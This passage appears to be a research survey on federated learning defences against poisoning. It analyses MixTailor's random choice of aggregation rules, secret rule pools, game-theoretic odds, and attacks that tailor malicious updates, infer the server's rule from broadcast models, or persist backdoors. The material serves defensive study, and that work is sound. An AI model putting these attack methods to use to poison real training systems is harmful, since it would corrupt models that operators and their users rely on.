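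| What the attack defeats | $q$ | $M/q$ | Guarantee holds if $\lambda L/\beta$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single rule | 1 | 64 | 63 |
| One family | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Two families | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Three families | 48 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Giving each family 32 versions instead of 16 would double both $M$ and $q$ and leave every family row unchanged. Adding a fifth family would raise $M/q$ to 5 for an attack that defeats one family. The strength of the pool therefore depends on the number of families and on whether their weaknesses differ.

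These four are not fully independent. The Krum attack of Fang and colleagues also works against Bulyan when Bulyan uses Krum internally. In one of MixTailor's tests, the geometric median was also vulnerable to $\varepsilon = 10$, the setting chosen to defeat the coordinate-wise median. An attack that defeats two families reduces $M/q$ from 4 to 2, and the guarantee then requires the surviving rules to push the model forwards more strongly than the defeated ones can push it backwards.

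Some of the 64 rules may add almost nothing. The standard coordinate-wise median never measures the distance between whole vectors, so changing the norm doesn't change the rule. Krum does change with the norm, but its guarantee becomes much weaker. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues prove that for a version of Krum that uses the $\ell_p$ norm,

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[R] - \nabla F \rVert^2 \leq 2\sigma^2\left(1 + d^{\,|p-2|/p}\left(1 + \frac{2f}{n-2f-2}\right)\right)$$

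where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the honest gradients and $d$ is the number of parameters in the model. With 12 clients, two of them malicious, the bound for ordinary Krum ($p = 2$) is $5.3\sigma^2$. For a model with a million parameters it rises to about $335\sigma^2$ at $p = 3$ and $590{,}000\sigma^2$ at $p = 16$. The true errors may be far smaller. But to derive a positive $\beta$ from this bound, the squared lengths of the output and the gradient must together exceed it, which is unrealistic for most of the Krum versions in the pool.

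The bound is looser still when clients' data are heterogeneous. For ordinary Krum with the same 12 clients, the paper's second theorem gives a bound of about $12.7\sigma^2 + 166\Delta^2$, where $\Delta^2$ is a limit on the average squared distance between each honest client's true gradient and the overall gradient. Even modest differences between clients can therefore account for most of the bound.

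The paper also has a convergence theorem, under which the gradient shrinks to zero with probability one if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. The theorem is about Krum with a general norm and covers the random mixture only indirectly, through the definition of robustness. It also applies to heterogeneous data, but its conditions must exclude some heterogeneous cases, because Allouah and colleagues later proved that no algorithm can remove all the error in that setting.

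Which rules were in the pool also mattered in practice. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues repeated the MNIST test, removing one family of rules at a time. Removing the Bulyan family cut the pool from 64 rules to 48 and raised accuracy by about two percentage points under both attacks. Accuracy fell when they removed the geometric median. They attribute the drop to the attacks, which target Krum and the coordinate-wise median and leave the geometric median as one of the stronger rules in the pool.

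A weak member can do much more harm than this. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, examined MixTailor using a standard tool from robust statistics. The sensitivity curve shows how far an aggregation rule's output moves when one more value $z$ joins a set $Y$, multiplied by the new number of values $N$:

$$\mathrm{SC}(z) = N\left(\mathrm{Agg}(Y \cup \{z\}) - \mathrm{Agg}(Y)\right)$$

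For a rule drawn at random, the relevant curve is the average of the curves of all rules in the pool. Schroth and colleagues pooled the plain average with Talwar's estimator, which averages the values within a cut-off distance and ignores the rest. The plain average's curve rises without limit as $z$ grows, so the mixture's curve does too, at half the slope. A pool of the median and Tukey's estimator, which gradually reduces the weight of distant values to zero, had a bounded curve.

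MixTailor can do better than its worst rule when every rule is bounded, because the good rounds can outweigh the bad ones, and it beat the worst rule in each of its published tests. Schroth and colleagues' conclusion that it is "only as good as its worst aggregator" is therefore too strong for bounded rules, but it is right when one rule has no limit on its output. If the plain average were one of 64 rules, an attacker could make up for the low odds of it being drawn by sending a vector 64 times as long. In terms of Proposition 1, $\lambda$ would be infinite and no pool would be large enough.

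They recommend choosing rules of similar robustness, which is sensible, but a pool also needs rules that fail under different attacks. The trimmed mean and the median are about equally robust, yet the same attack works on both. Nabavirazavi, Taheri and Iyengar (2024), in *Enhancing federated learning robustness through randomization and mixture*, proposed a similar scheme that switches at random between just two rules. With so small a pool, an attack that defeats one rule brings $M/q$ down to 2.

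### What it costs to design an attack

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also argue that random choice makes attacks more expensive to design. Let $T_i$ be the number of elementary operations an attacker needs to tailor an attack to rule $i$ with a given precision. Precision here means the angle between the server's output and the exact reverse of the honest result. They put the cost of attacking MixTailor at no less than the order of

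$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} T_i$$

Their reasoning is that an attacker who did less work than this would fail to break at least one of the rules.

But the attacker doesn't have to break every rule. Under Proposition 1, the guarantee no longer holds once enough rules fail, or once a few fail badly enough. The sum is also valid only if work on one rule never helps with another, which is false for the trimmed mean and the median. The paper treats versions of a rule that differ only in a random setting as equally hard to attack, because the attacker can target their shared structure. By that reasoning, the 16 versions of Krum should count as one target, and the sum should have roughly four terms instead of 64.

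Even if the attacker's work were the full sum, it would grow only in proportion to the number of rules. In cryptography, a little more work for the defender can multiply the attacker's work enough to make an attack infeasible. Here, 64 attacks that each need little computation still need fairly little in total, and the standard attacks on Krum and the median are of this kind.

The more important protection comes from conflicts between the rules. If only a small $\varepsilon$ defeats Krum and only a large one defeats the median, no amount of computing will find an $\varepsilon$ that defeats both. According to an appendix to the MixTailor paper, no such $\varepsilon$ exists if the honest updates vary enough. This condition is hard to reconcile with the theorem in *Fall of Empires*, in which more variation makes the median easier to reverse. It also fits poorly with MixTailor's results on CIFAR-10,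 where $\varepsilon = 0.1$ corrupted Krum early in training and also defeated the median.

The same appendix describes an attack on the whole pool. The attacker looks for malicious updates that minimise the inner product between the aggregate and the honest average under whichever rule resists best. If even that inner product is negative, the attack defeats every rule in the pool, so drawing one at random doesn't help. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and they leave approximate solutions to future work. But an attacker doesn't need to solve it in general. If all the malicious clients send the reversed honest average, as in the paper's experiments, the only unknown is $\varepsilon$, and the attacker can try many values.

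### Varying the structure or varying the parameters

A server could also randomize a single rule, for example by running Krum on a random subset of clients each round. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues accept that this helps to some extent, but argue that varying the structure of the rule is better. An attacker who knows that the server always uses Krum can run it on many random subsets and find an update that Krum selects in most of them. If the server might use the median instead, that update may achieve nothing.

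The differences between Krum and the median support this argument. An attack on Krum has to stay close to the honest updates whichever subset the server uses, but an attack on the median does not. Switching between the two rules changes the kind of update that succeeds, while resampling mostly changes how often a given update succeeds.

The distinction between changing a rule's structure and changing its parameters isn't always clear-cut, however. When Yang and colleagues tested centered clipping, the maximum length $\tau$ determined whether an attack was devastating or nearly harmless, although the rule's structure stayed the same. A parameter can matter a great deal if it changes which updates get through or how much they count. MixTailor's pool varies both structure and parameters, with four structures and 16 norms for each. The paper argues for varying structure but doesn't directly compare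 this with subsampling. Such a comparison would need to test each method against an attacker who simulates its randomness.

### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues trained a small neural network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using 12 clients, two of them malicious. Training ran for 50,000 rounds on MNIST and 40,000 on CIFAR-10. In each round, every honest client computed one gradient on a small batch of examples. The malicious clients saw the honest gradients and sent the reversed average, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1 to defeat Krum or 10 to defeat the median. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on the plain average of the ten honest gradients, as if the server knew which clients to ignore.

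When the MNIST data was divided evenly at random, MixTailor came within 1% of the reference model's accuracy under both attacks. Its accuracy also fluctuated much less during training than Krum's or the median's. In another test, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and larger batches, Krum failed but MixTailor did not. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues attribute the difference to the median and the geometric median in MixTailor's pool.

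On CIFAR-10, MixTailor withstood the attack at both values of $\varepsilon$, while the median failed at both. But the median also failed to converge at a learning rate of 0.1 with no malicious clients, so some of MixTailor's advantage may reflect how poorly the median suits the task.

The test with heterogeneous data was extreme, since each honest client held images of only one digit. The malicious clients used $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The model still learned steadily with MixTailor, but the test also used resampling, which mixes the clients' updates before aggregation so that they differ less. The result shows that MixTailor works with resampling, but it is weaker evidence that switching rules alone can cope with heterogeneous data.

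In another test, four of the 12 clients were malicious and used $\varepsilon = 10$. Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ clients, or 19 here, so the pool shrank to the 48 rules in the other three families. The geometric median was vulnerable, and MixTailor again did better than the worst rule. If the attack defeated every version of both medians, $M/q$ was only 1.5, and the guarantee would have required $\lambda L/\beta$ below 0.5. More malicious clients weaken a pool by making each rule easier to defeat and by ruling out the rules that need the most clients.

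Two other attacks did less damage. In the first, the attacker chose at random between a small and a large $\varepsilon$, which was less effective against each rule than the attack tailored to it. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues explain that a poisoning attack has to continue in the same way for several rounds to be effective. The second, *A Little Is Enough*, shifts each coordinate by a small multiple of the standard deviation of the honest updates. Without momentum, every rule in the comparison withstood this attack, so the test provides little evidence about the benefit of switching.

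### An attacker who guesses the rule

Because all of these attacks were designed without MixTailor in mind, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues added an adaptive attacker, who adjusts $\varepsilon$ in every round by simulating the server. When the server uses Krum, the attacker runs Krum on the honest gradients together with malicious ones at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10, then sends the version whose result has the lowest inner product with the true gradient. The attacker does the same for a server that uses the median. When the server uses MixTailor, the attacker picks one of the 64 rules at random and finds the best of the four values against that rule.

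| Server's method | Accuracy on MNIST under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Krum | 83–85% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 85–87% |
| MixTailor | 91.8–92.6% |
| Honest gradients only (reference) | 97.6–97.7% |

MixTailor clearly did best of the three, but the comparison favours it. The attacker always simulated the right rule against Krum and the median, whereas against MixTailor it guessed the exact rule in one round out of 64 on average and the right family in one out of four. When it guessed the wrong family, it chose $\varepsilon$ to suit a rule unlike the one in use. This resembles choosing $\varepsilon$ at random, which the same paper had found to be less effective.

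A better attacker would test against the whole pool, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, by running all 64 rules for each value of $\varepsilon$ and sending the version with the lowest average inner product. When the server draws a rule with equal odds, that average is the expected inner product, so this attacker would do at least as much expected damage in the round as the guessing attacker, using the same four values of $\varepsilon$. The attacker would need to know only the honest updates, the pool and the odds, all of which are known to the attacker under the paper's threat model.

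Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues had the attacker simulate only one rule so that the attack would take about as much computation as those on Krum and the median. This makes the comparison of computing time fair, but real attackers don't face this limit. By the paper's measurements, running the whole pool once would take about a third of a second on a single graphics processor. Testing all four values would take about 1.3 seconds per round, or roughly 18 hours for the full 50,000 rounds.

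Another weakness is that none of the four values of $\varepsilon$ lies between 1 and 10. In the worked example, which has the same number of clients, $\varepsilon = 5$ defeated both Krum and the median. A finer search might show whether the real pool has a similar weak spot. The attacker also sends the same vector from both malicious clients and moves only along the honest direction, whereas attacks such as those of Fang and colleagues adjust each parameter separately.

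Even under this weak attack, the model trained with MixTailor misread about 7.8% of the test digits, compared with about 2.4% for the reference model. MixTailor outperformed Krum and the median under these conditions, but the test doesn't establish how it would perform against a best response, the attack that does the most damage on average given the odds of drawing each rule.

### Running time and other limits

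Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues describe MixTailor's robustness as a free lunch, because the server runs only one rule per round and the clients do no extra work. On average, a round takes as much computation as the average rule in the pool. They measured the following times with 12 clients on a T4 graphics processor.

| Method | Microseconds per round |
|---|---|
| Plain average of honest gradients | 60 |
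| Coordinate-wise median | 153 |
| Krum | 2,176 |
| MixTailor | 4,980 |
| Bulyan | 6,700 |

MixTailor took more than twice as long as Krum and over 30 times as long as the median, so it adds time compared with all but the slower rules in its own pool. The measurements covered just ten rounds, so MixTailor's figure depends heavily on which rules the server happened to draw. A delay of five milliseconds is trivial if clients need seconds or minutes to train. The delay could matter in larger systems, because Krum and Bulyan compare every pair of updates. With a hundred times as many clients, the work of comparing pairs would grow ten-thousandfold.

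Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues leave open how to compute MixTailor efficiently when cryptography hides individual updates from the server. They also leave open how to extend it to systems that have no central server or whose clients report at different times.

The MixTailor paper reports that under each attack tested, some rule in the pool did better than MixTailor. An operator who knew which attack was coming would do better to use that rule in every round. Drawing a rule at random helps when the operator doesn't know, but it loses accuracy in rounds when the server draws a weaker rule. It is worthwhile only if no single rule does well under all the attacks the operator has reason to fear.

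MixTailor isn't designed to stop backdoors, and robustness averaged over many rounds offers little protection against them. An attacker who needs only one successful round can send the same update repeatedly until it works. If the attack works on one family of rules in four, the chance that the server avoids that family for ten rounds in a row is $0.75^{10}$, or less than 6%.

A similar problem arises with untargeted attacks if a single bad round can do lasting harm. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues restrict their claims to training in which the gradients are small enough that one poisoned round can't change the accuracy much. Their experiments meet this condition, with tens of thousands of rounds and a learning rate of 0.001. In many federated systems, clients train for several steps before they report, so there are fewer rounds and each can change the model more. This leaves less opportunity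 to repair the damage from an unlucky draw.

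## Hiding the pool, and what attackers can infer from the model

MixTailor hides from the attacker only which aggregation rule the server will draw next. A server could also hide which rules are in its pool and how often it uses each. Zhao and colleagues, from Xi'an Jiaotong University and Alibaba, studied how much this helps. They call a server that reveals its defence a white-box server and one that hides it a black-box server.

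They acknowledge that hiding a single fixed rule is risky, because malicious clients can try one attack after another until one works. They therefore recommend drawing a rule at random each round from a secret pool.

### How much probability the surviving rules need

Theorem 1 in the paper extends MixTailor's condition to unequal odds. Suppose the server draws rule $i$ with probability $p_i$. Let $A$ be the largest backward push from any defeated rule, and $B$ the smallest forward push from any surviving one, both measured by the inner product with the honest average. The server's average step points the right way if

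$$\sum_{i\ \text{survives}} p_i > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

The derivation follows the one for MixTailor, and with equal odds the condition becomes $M/q > 1 + A/B$, the same form as before.

Choosing between the rules with unequal odds can help when they fail under different attacks. In the worked example with 12 clients, the attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ makes Krum move the model by −0.1 and the median by 0.5, so the server must use the median in more than 0.1/0.6, or 17%, of rounds to make progress on average. At $\varepsilon = 10$, Krum moves the model by 1 and the median by −0.8, so the server must use Krum in more than 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of rounds. A server that uses Krum in between 44% and 83% of rounds makes progress on average under both attacks. At $\varepsilon = 5$, no choice of odds can help because both rules move the model backwards.

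Theorem 2 concerns the whole of training. Let $\kappa_i$ be the constant of rule $i$ in the distance condition, and let $G_g^2$ be a limit on the squared distance between any honest client's true gradient and the overall gradient. With a suitable learning rate and momentum, the average squared gradient over training is at most a set of terms that vanish as the number of rounds grows, plus

$$15\, G_g^2 \sum_i p_i \kappa_i$$

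Zhao and colleagues suggest reducing this remainder by giving more probability to the more robust rules. But the bound is a weighted average across the rules, so it is lowest when the server uses the single most robust rule in every round. With one in five clients malicious, the proved constants are 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the median and 7.8 for Krum. Choosing among the three with equal probability gives an average of 5.9, more than twice the constant for the trimmed mean alone.

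The bound can't show a benefit from switching because each $\kappa_i$ describes the worst possible attack on rule $i$, as if the attacker could make the worst attack on every rule at once. Neither theorem depends on whether the attacker knows the pool. The argument for keeping the pool secret uses a separate inequality.

### From a maximum to an expectation

For this argument, Zhao and colleagues let the constant depend on the attack as well as the rule. Write $\kappa_{ij}$ for the damage that attack $i$ does to rule $j$. An attacker who knows the pool and the odds can choose the attack with the highest average damage:

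$$\max_i \sum_j p_j \kappa_{ij}$$

An attacker who doesn't know the pool has to choose in some other way. If it uses attack $i$ with probability $a_i$, then

$$\sum_i a_i \sum_j p_j \kappa_{ij} \;\leq\; \max_i \sum_j p_j \kappa_{ij}$$

Zhao and colleagues write that a black-box server reduces the damage from a maximum to an expectation. The expected damage from a blindly chosen attack is no greater than the damage from the best attack, but only because the average of any list of numbers is at most its largest member. The inequality doesn't show how large the difference is. If the attacker happens to choose the best attack, or finds it later, the damage reaches the maximum and secrecy gives no protection.

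Fang and colleagues tested attacks on aggregation rules other than the ones the attacks were designed for, and the results suggest how much switching rules could help. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the error rate on MNIST, and the average if the server used the three rules equally often. They trained each model with one rule throughout, so the last column is only a rough guide to the effect of switching rules during training.

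| Attack designed for | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 56 | 3 | 5 | 21.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 13 | 7 | 6.7 |

An attacker who knows the pool would use the Krum attack and add 21.3 points. One who chooses between the two attacks at random would add 14 on average, so secrecy would reduce the damage by about seven points. But an attacker could easily choose the Krum attack without knowing the pool, since Krum is a well-known rule and the attack does enormous damage whenever the server draws Krum. A server that openly used the median in every round would lose at most seven points to either attack, half as much as the secret mixture loses to an attacker who chooses at random.

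An attacker who starts with the wrong attack can also correct the mistake. Zhao and colleagues warn that attackers can find the weakness of a fixed secret rule by trial and error, and the same applies to a secret pool with fixed odds. The rule drawn changes from round to round, but each attack's average effect stays much the same over a stretch of training. The attacker can use one attack for a few dozen rounds, check how well the new models classify its own data, then switch to another and compare. Random draws make each comparison noisier, so the search takes longer than it would against a fixed rule.

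### Tests on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10

Zhao and colleagues tested these ideas on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer). The server sampled 40 of the 200 clients (20%) in each round. Between 2.5% and 10% of all clients were malicious. At 2.5%, there are five malicious clients, and about a third of rounds would include none of them.

The four rules in the pool were Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. The Krum implementation averaged the ten updates with the lowest scores, so it was MultiKrum. This makes it safer to include in a pool than the original Krum.

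The tailored attacks came from two families, each with a version for every rule in the pool. In both, the attacker averages the honest updates it can see and adds a harmful vector, adjusting the vector's length to suit the rule. In the Fang attack, the vector pushes each parameter in the direction opposite to its sign in the honest average. The second family, from Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), also allows the vector to point directly opposite the honest average, or to lower each parameter in proportion to how much the honest updates vary there.

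The researchers compared three kinds of server. The first announced one fixed rule, and the attacker used the version of the attack tailored to that rule. The second drew its rules from a known pool, and the attacker used whichever of the four versions did the most damage overall. The third drew from a secret pool, either with equal odds or with odds that depended on a root dataset.

Damage here means the accuracy lost compared with plain averaging and no attack, including any accuracy that a robust rule loses even when every client is honest. The results appear in graphs, and the text gives their order but not the size of the differences. On both datasets, the servers with secret pools lost the least accuracy under tailored attacks, and the one with the root dataset did best. The order stayed the same with 500 or 1,000 clients and at three levels of heterogeneity on CIFAR-10.

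Switching rules brought no clear benefit against three attacks designed without any particular rule in mind: random noise, training on wrong labels, and *A Little Is Enough*. Fixed rules and random draws did about equally well against them.

The comparison between the known and the secret pool shows that the choice of attack matters, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could work out the right choice during training. If both servers draw with equal odds, they run the same procedure, and the only difference is which attack the researchers send. They sent the known pool the most damaging of the four attacks, so the secret pool could only do as well or better, apart from random variation between training runs.

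The informed attacker was also weaker than it could have been. It chose among four existing attacks, each tailored to a single rule, instead of designing one against the mixture. For example, it could have scaled the harmful vector to do the most damage on average across all four rules, or trained an attack by reinforcement learning. The measured damage is therefore a lower bound on what an informed attacker could do to a known pool.

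Zhao and colleagues say switching helps because it interrupts the attack. When the server draws a rule that resists the attack, that round doesn't add to the damage from earlier rounds. Client sampling has a similar effect because the number of malicious clients varies from round to round. An experiment by Fang and colleagues supports this idea. When they attacked the median in only a random fraction of rounds, the error rate was lower than when they attacked in every round. But the benefit of switching comes from the random draw, so a server gets it whether or not the pool is secret.

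### Odds that depend on a root dataset

The server that did best in these tests used its root dataset to reset the probability of choosing each rule every round. Like a server running FLTrust, it first computed its own update. When the clients' updates arrived, it ran every rule in the pool and compared each result with its own update. It then picked one result at random, with probability proportional to that similarity.

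For example, suppose the four results have similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their probabilities are about 35%, 29%, 29% and 6%. The attack has probably defeated the last rule, which would have had a 25% chance if all four were equally likely. A result that points away from the server's update has a negative similarity and would need a probability of zero, since a probability can't be negative.

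Besides hiding information, this method lets the server learn something about the current attack after the clients have committed to their updates, and use it in the same round. Even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works, the server is unlikely to choose a rule that the attack has clearly defeated. To get around this, the attacker would have to make the harmful result resemble the server's own update, which limits the damage.

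The experiments don't separate this advantage from the advantage of secrecy, because none of them tests a server that weights its odds this way but makes its pool public. They also don't compare the method with FLTrust. The method shares FLTrust's main weakness, because root data that differ from the clients' data could lead the server to favour the wrong rule. It also needs more computation than a simple random draw, because the server has to train on its own data and run every rule in each round.

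### What the broadcast model reveals

Clients need the current model in order to train it, so the server can't hide the result of each aggregation. An attacker who receives the models from two consecutive rounds can subtract one from the other:

$$\theta^{t+1} - \theta^t = \eta R$$

This gives the vector the server computed, up to the learning rate $\eta$. An attacker who doesn't know $\eta$ still knows the vector's direction. Sampling clients does little to hide the model from the attacker. With 20 malicious clients among 200 and 40 sampled per round, at least one malicious client receives the model in more than 99% of rounds. With five malicious clients, the figure is 68%.

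Some rules are easy to recognise. The original Krum returns one client's update unchanged, so if a model with a million parameters moves exactly along a malicious client's update, the server has almost certainly used Krum or a close relative. An attacker who targets Krum therefore finds out straight away whether the attack succeeded.

An informed attacker, who sees the honest updates, can identify other rules by running each candidate rule on the same updates and checking which result matches the change in the model. In the example with updates of 1, 4, 5, 6 and −66, a change of 5 indicates Krum, 4 the median, 3.3 the trimmed mean and −10 the plain average. Two rules may give the same result when there is only one parameter, as the median and the geometric median do here, but this is very unlikely with a million parameters unless the rules are practically the same.

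The attacker needs a list of candidates that includes the server's rules. Such a list is easy to draw up because most servers will use published rules, though settings such as the number of values to trim make it longer. If the server has invented its own rule, nothing on the list will match exactly. The attacker would then know that the rule is unfamiliar, and could still look for the closest match or go back to trial and error.

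An attacker who can't see the honest updates has less information, but the length of the aggregate can help it infer which aggregation rule the server is using. In the 12-client example, each honest update has a squared length of about 51, of which 50 is noise. If all 12 clients are honest, averaging their updates reduces the squared length to about 5, and taking the median reduces it to about 7, but Krum leaves it at around 50 because it passes on one client's noise in full. The attacker can find the usual length of an honest update by letting its own clients train honestly. It could then easily recognise Krum, but would find it much harder to distinguish the median from the average.

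The server could add random noise to each model to hide which rule it used, but enough noise to do this would stop the model from learning. In the same example, Krum's result and the plain average are about seven units apart. Suppose the model has a million parameters and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 to each. An attacker who runs both rules and picks the one whose result is nearer to the noisy model would still be right 69% of the time. The noise vector would be about 7,000 units long, compared with 1 for the honest signal.

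An attacker that can identify which rule the server drew in each past round soon knows the whole pool. If the server draws from four rules with equal odds, the attacker will have seen all four after about eight rounds on average. With 64 rules, the size of the pool in MixTailor, this takes about 304 rounds. MixTailor trained for 50,000 rounds on MNIST.

The attacker can estimate the odds by counting. If a rule has probability $p$, the standard error of its observed share after $T$ rounds is

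$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

For a rule with a 25% share, estimating that share by counting gives an error of about four percentage points after 100 rounds and 1.4 points after 1,000. Errors this small will rarely change which attack is best. Counting works less well when the odds depend on a root dataset, because the odds change every round and the count gives only their average.

Inferring the pool from the model doesn't help the attacker predict which rule the server will draw next, because each draw is independent of the earlier ones. Once the pool is known, the server is left with the protection that MixTailor offers. Secrecy can still delay an attacker. A delay of a few hundred rounds hardly matters if training lasts for 50,000, but it could cover most of the training if the system needs only a few hundred.

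### Published attacks that learn from the model

No published attack appears to identify a server's aggregation rule from the models it broadcasts. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues write that an attacker "will eventually learn the aggregation rule", but don't show how. Several published attacks do something similar, and they suggest that an attacker may not need to identify the rule.

The closest is an attack by McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*. Their attacker wants to plant a backdoor. It sees only the models that the server sends out, and it knows neither the rule nor the honest updates. Before each new update, it estimates whether its previous ones got through:

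1. It splits its own data into several parts, adds the trigger to a different share of the images in each, and trains a reference model on each part.
2. It trains a simple classifier to distinguish the outputs of the poisoned reference models from those of the clean ones.
3. It shows the server's model some images containing the trigger and records how often the classifier judges the output to come from a poisoned model.

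The attacker makes its next update more like an honest one if the share is low, and more harmful if it is high. McGaughey and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets against nine robust defences and report that it raised the backdoor's success rate by 47.07% on average.

Hiding the pool would not affect this attacker, because it does not use knowledge of which rules the pool contains. Switching rules would make its feedback less reliable, since equally well-disguised updates might get through in one round and fail in the next. But a backdoor that gets through in some rounds can persist in the model, so the attacker could probably find a level of disguise that works often enough.

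*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) presents another attack that uses past results to adjust to an unknown defence. Its malicious clients send updates that are consistent across rounds, which defeats FLDetector because it flags inconsistent clients. Yang and colleagues could not build a tailored attack against FLDetector.

To replay candidate rules, an attacker needs the honest updates, which clients don't normally see. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious clients who reconstruct other clients' training data during federated learning. Robust aggregation did not reliably prevent this, and some defences improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15%. An attacker who recovered enough of the honest clients' data could use it to estimate their updates and then replay the rules.

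*DIST-FL* (2026) describes a replay attack in which a malicious server targets honest clients. The aggregation runs inside protected hardware, so the server can't read the individual updates, but it can run Krum again with one client left out. If the result changes, Krum had chosen the missing client, and the server now knows that client's update. The attack shows how much a single output of Krum can reveal, although a malicious client couldn't use it because clients can't rerun the server's aggregation.

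### Which secrets a server can rely on

Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on a secret design. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder made open design one of their principles for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

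Kerckhoffs' principle allows some secrets. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, a secret is reasonable if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness is acceptable as long as the attacker is assumed to know its distribution.

The next draw meets these conditions because the server makes a new one every round, and earlier draws don't help anyone predict it. The pool doesn't meet them, partly because it is hard to replace. If it leaked, the server would need other robust rules that fail under different attacks, and there are few families to choose from. Every model clients receive also gives them new evidence about the pool.

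Hiding the pool may still be worthwhile as an extra precaution. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes using secrecy as one measure among many from relying on it as the main protection, and calls the latter risky at best. A server that has chosen its rules and odds to withstand an informed attacker loses little robustness by keeping them secret, and doing so may slow down less capable attackers.

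However, outside researchers can't look for weaknesses in a secret pool, and clients have to trust the operator's word that the defence works. An operator might also include a weak rule, believing that nobody will find out. Original Krum would be tempting because it does well against many attacks, but it is also the rule that an attacker can recognise most easily and exploit most severely. It is safer to choose each rule's odds on the assumption that the attacker will learn them.

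## Setting the odds by solving a game

In MixTailor, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues gave every rule in the pool the same probability. A server that knows roughly how much damage each attack does under each rule can usually use game theory to calculate better probabilities.

### Two rules and two attacks

Suppose the pool contains Krum and the median, and the attacker can choose between two attacks, A and B. The table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses for each pairing of rule and attack.

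| | Server uses Krum | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40 | 10 |
| Attack B | 5 | 30 |

The attacker knows the server's odds but not its next draw. If the server always uses Krum, the attacker picks A and the model loses 40 points. If it always uses the median, the attacker picks B and the model loses 30. With equal odds, the model loses 25 points on average under A and 17.5 under B, so the attacker picks A.

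Equal odds beat both fixed rules here, but they use Krum too often. If the server uses Krum with probability $p$, the average losses are

$$\text{A: } 40p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 30p \qquad\quad \text{B: } 5p + 30(1-p) = 30 - 25p$$

A larger $p$ makes A more damaging and B less so. The attacker will pick whichever does more damage, so the server does best at $p = 4/11$, or about 36%, where each attack does about 20.9 points of damage. Knowing the odds then no longer helps the attacker choose between them.

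This is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses. A random choice with fixed odds is called a mixed strategy, and the attacker can use one too. If the attacker sends A with probability 5/11 and B otherwise, the model loses 20.9 points on average whichever rule the server uses. The server can therefore limit the average loss to 20.9 points, and the attacker can prevent it from falling lower.

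John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet when each side has a finite number of options. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the damage that attack $i$ does under rule $j$, let $p_j$ be the server's odds and let $q_i$ be the attacker's. His minimax theorem says that

$$\min_p \max_i \sum_j p_j \ell_{ij} \;=\; \max_q \min_j \sum_i q_i \ell_{ij}$$

The number on both sides is the value of the game. A pair of strategies that achieves it is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own odds. For larger tables, the server can find its odds by linear programming, a fast, standard method. It chooses the odds $p_j$ that give the smallest $v$ such that $\sum_j p_j \ell_{ij} \leq v$ for every attack $i$.

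### When better odds make a difference

If the attacker also has a third attack, C, that causes a loss of 28 points under either rule, no odds can bring the loss below 28. Using the median alone loses 30, so switching now reduces the loss by only two points, compared with nine before. Choosing Krum with any probability between 8% and 60% achieves this, so equal odds work as well as carefully calculated ones.

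Attack C would be easy to overlook in tests of one rule at a time, because A does more damage to Krum and B does more to the median. C is the best attack only against a server that mixes the two rules. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) states that choosing at random among several equally good functions beats using any one of them against an opponent who knows the odds but not the draw, provided that no single input is bad for all of them. C violates that condition because it damages both rules.

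A more realistic table uses the error rates that Fang and colleagues measured on MNIST. If the server picks Krum, the trimmed mean and the median with equal odds, an informed attacker can add 21.3 points to the error. In the game's solution, the server picks the median with probability 28/29 and Krum with probability 1/29, and never uses the trimmed mean. The attacker can then add only 6.8 points.

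Almost all of this improvement comes from rarely using Krum. The median alone would lose 7 points, so mixing gains about a quarter of a point, which is less than the rounding in the original figures. For this table, the calculation is mainly useful for showing which rule to prefer.

Solving the game also keeps near-copies of a rule from skewing the odds. Suppose the pool in the invented example held three almost identical versions of Krum and one median. With equal odds, some version of Krum would be used 75% of the time, and attack A would cause a loss of 32.5 points, more than the median alone loses under any attack. The solved odds would still give Krum 4/11 in total, however many versions there were.

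The solution never needs more rules than there are attacks in the table. A server that tested MixTailor's 64 rules against two attacks could keep only two of the rules and do just as well against those attacks. But one of the discarded rules might be the only one that resists an attack missing from the table.

### Learning the odds by simulation

A server doesn't know in advance how much damage each attack would do under each aggregation rule. In *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning*, Wanyun Xie and colleagues propose RobustTailor, in which the server simulates the game against an attacker and picks a rule at random using the odds it learns. They derive convergence guarantees for RobustTailor, and in their experiments with challenging attacks it performed nearly as well as the upper bound, a server with perfect knowledge of the honest clients.

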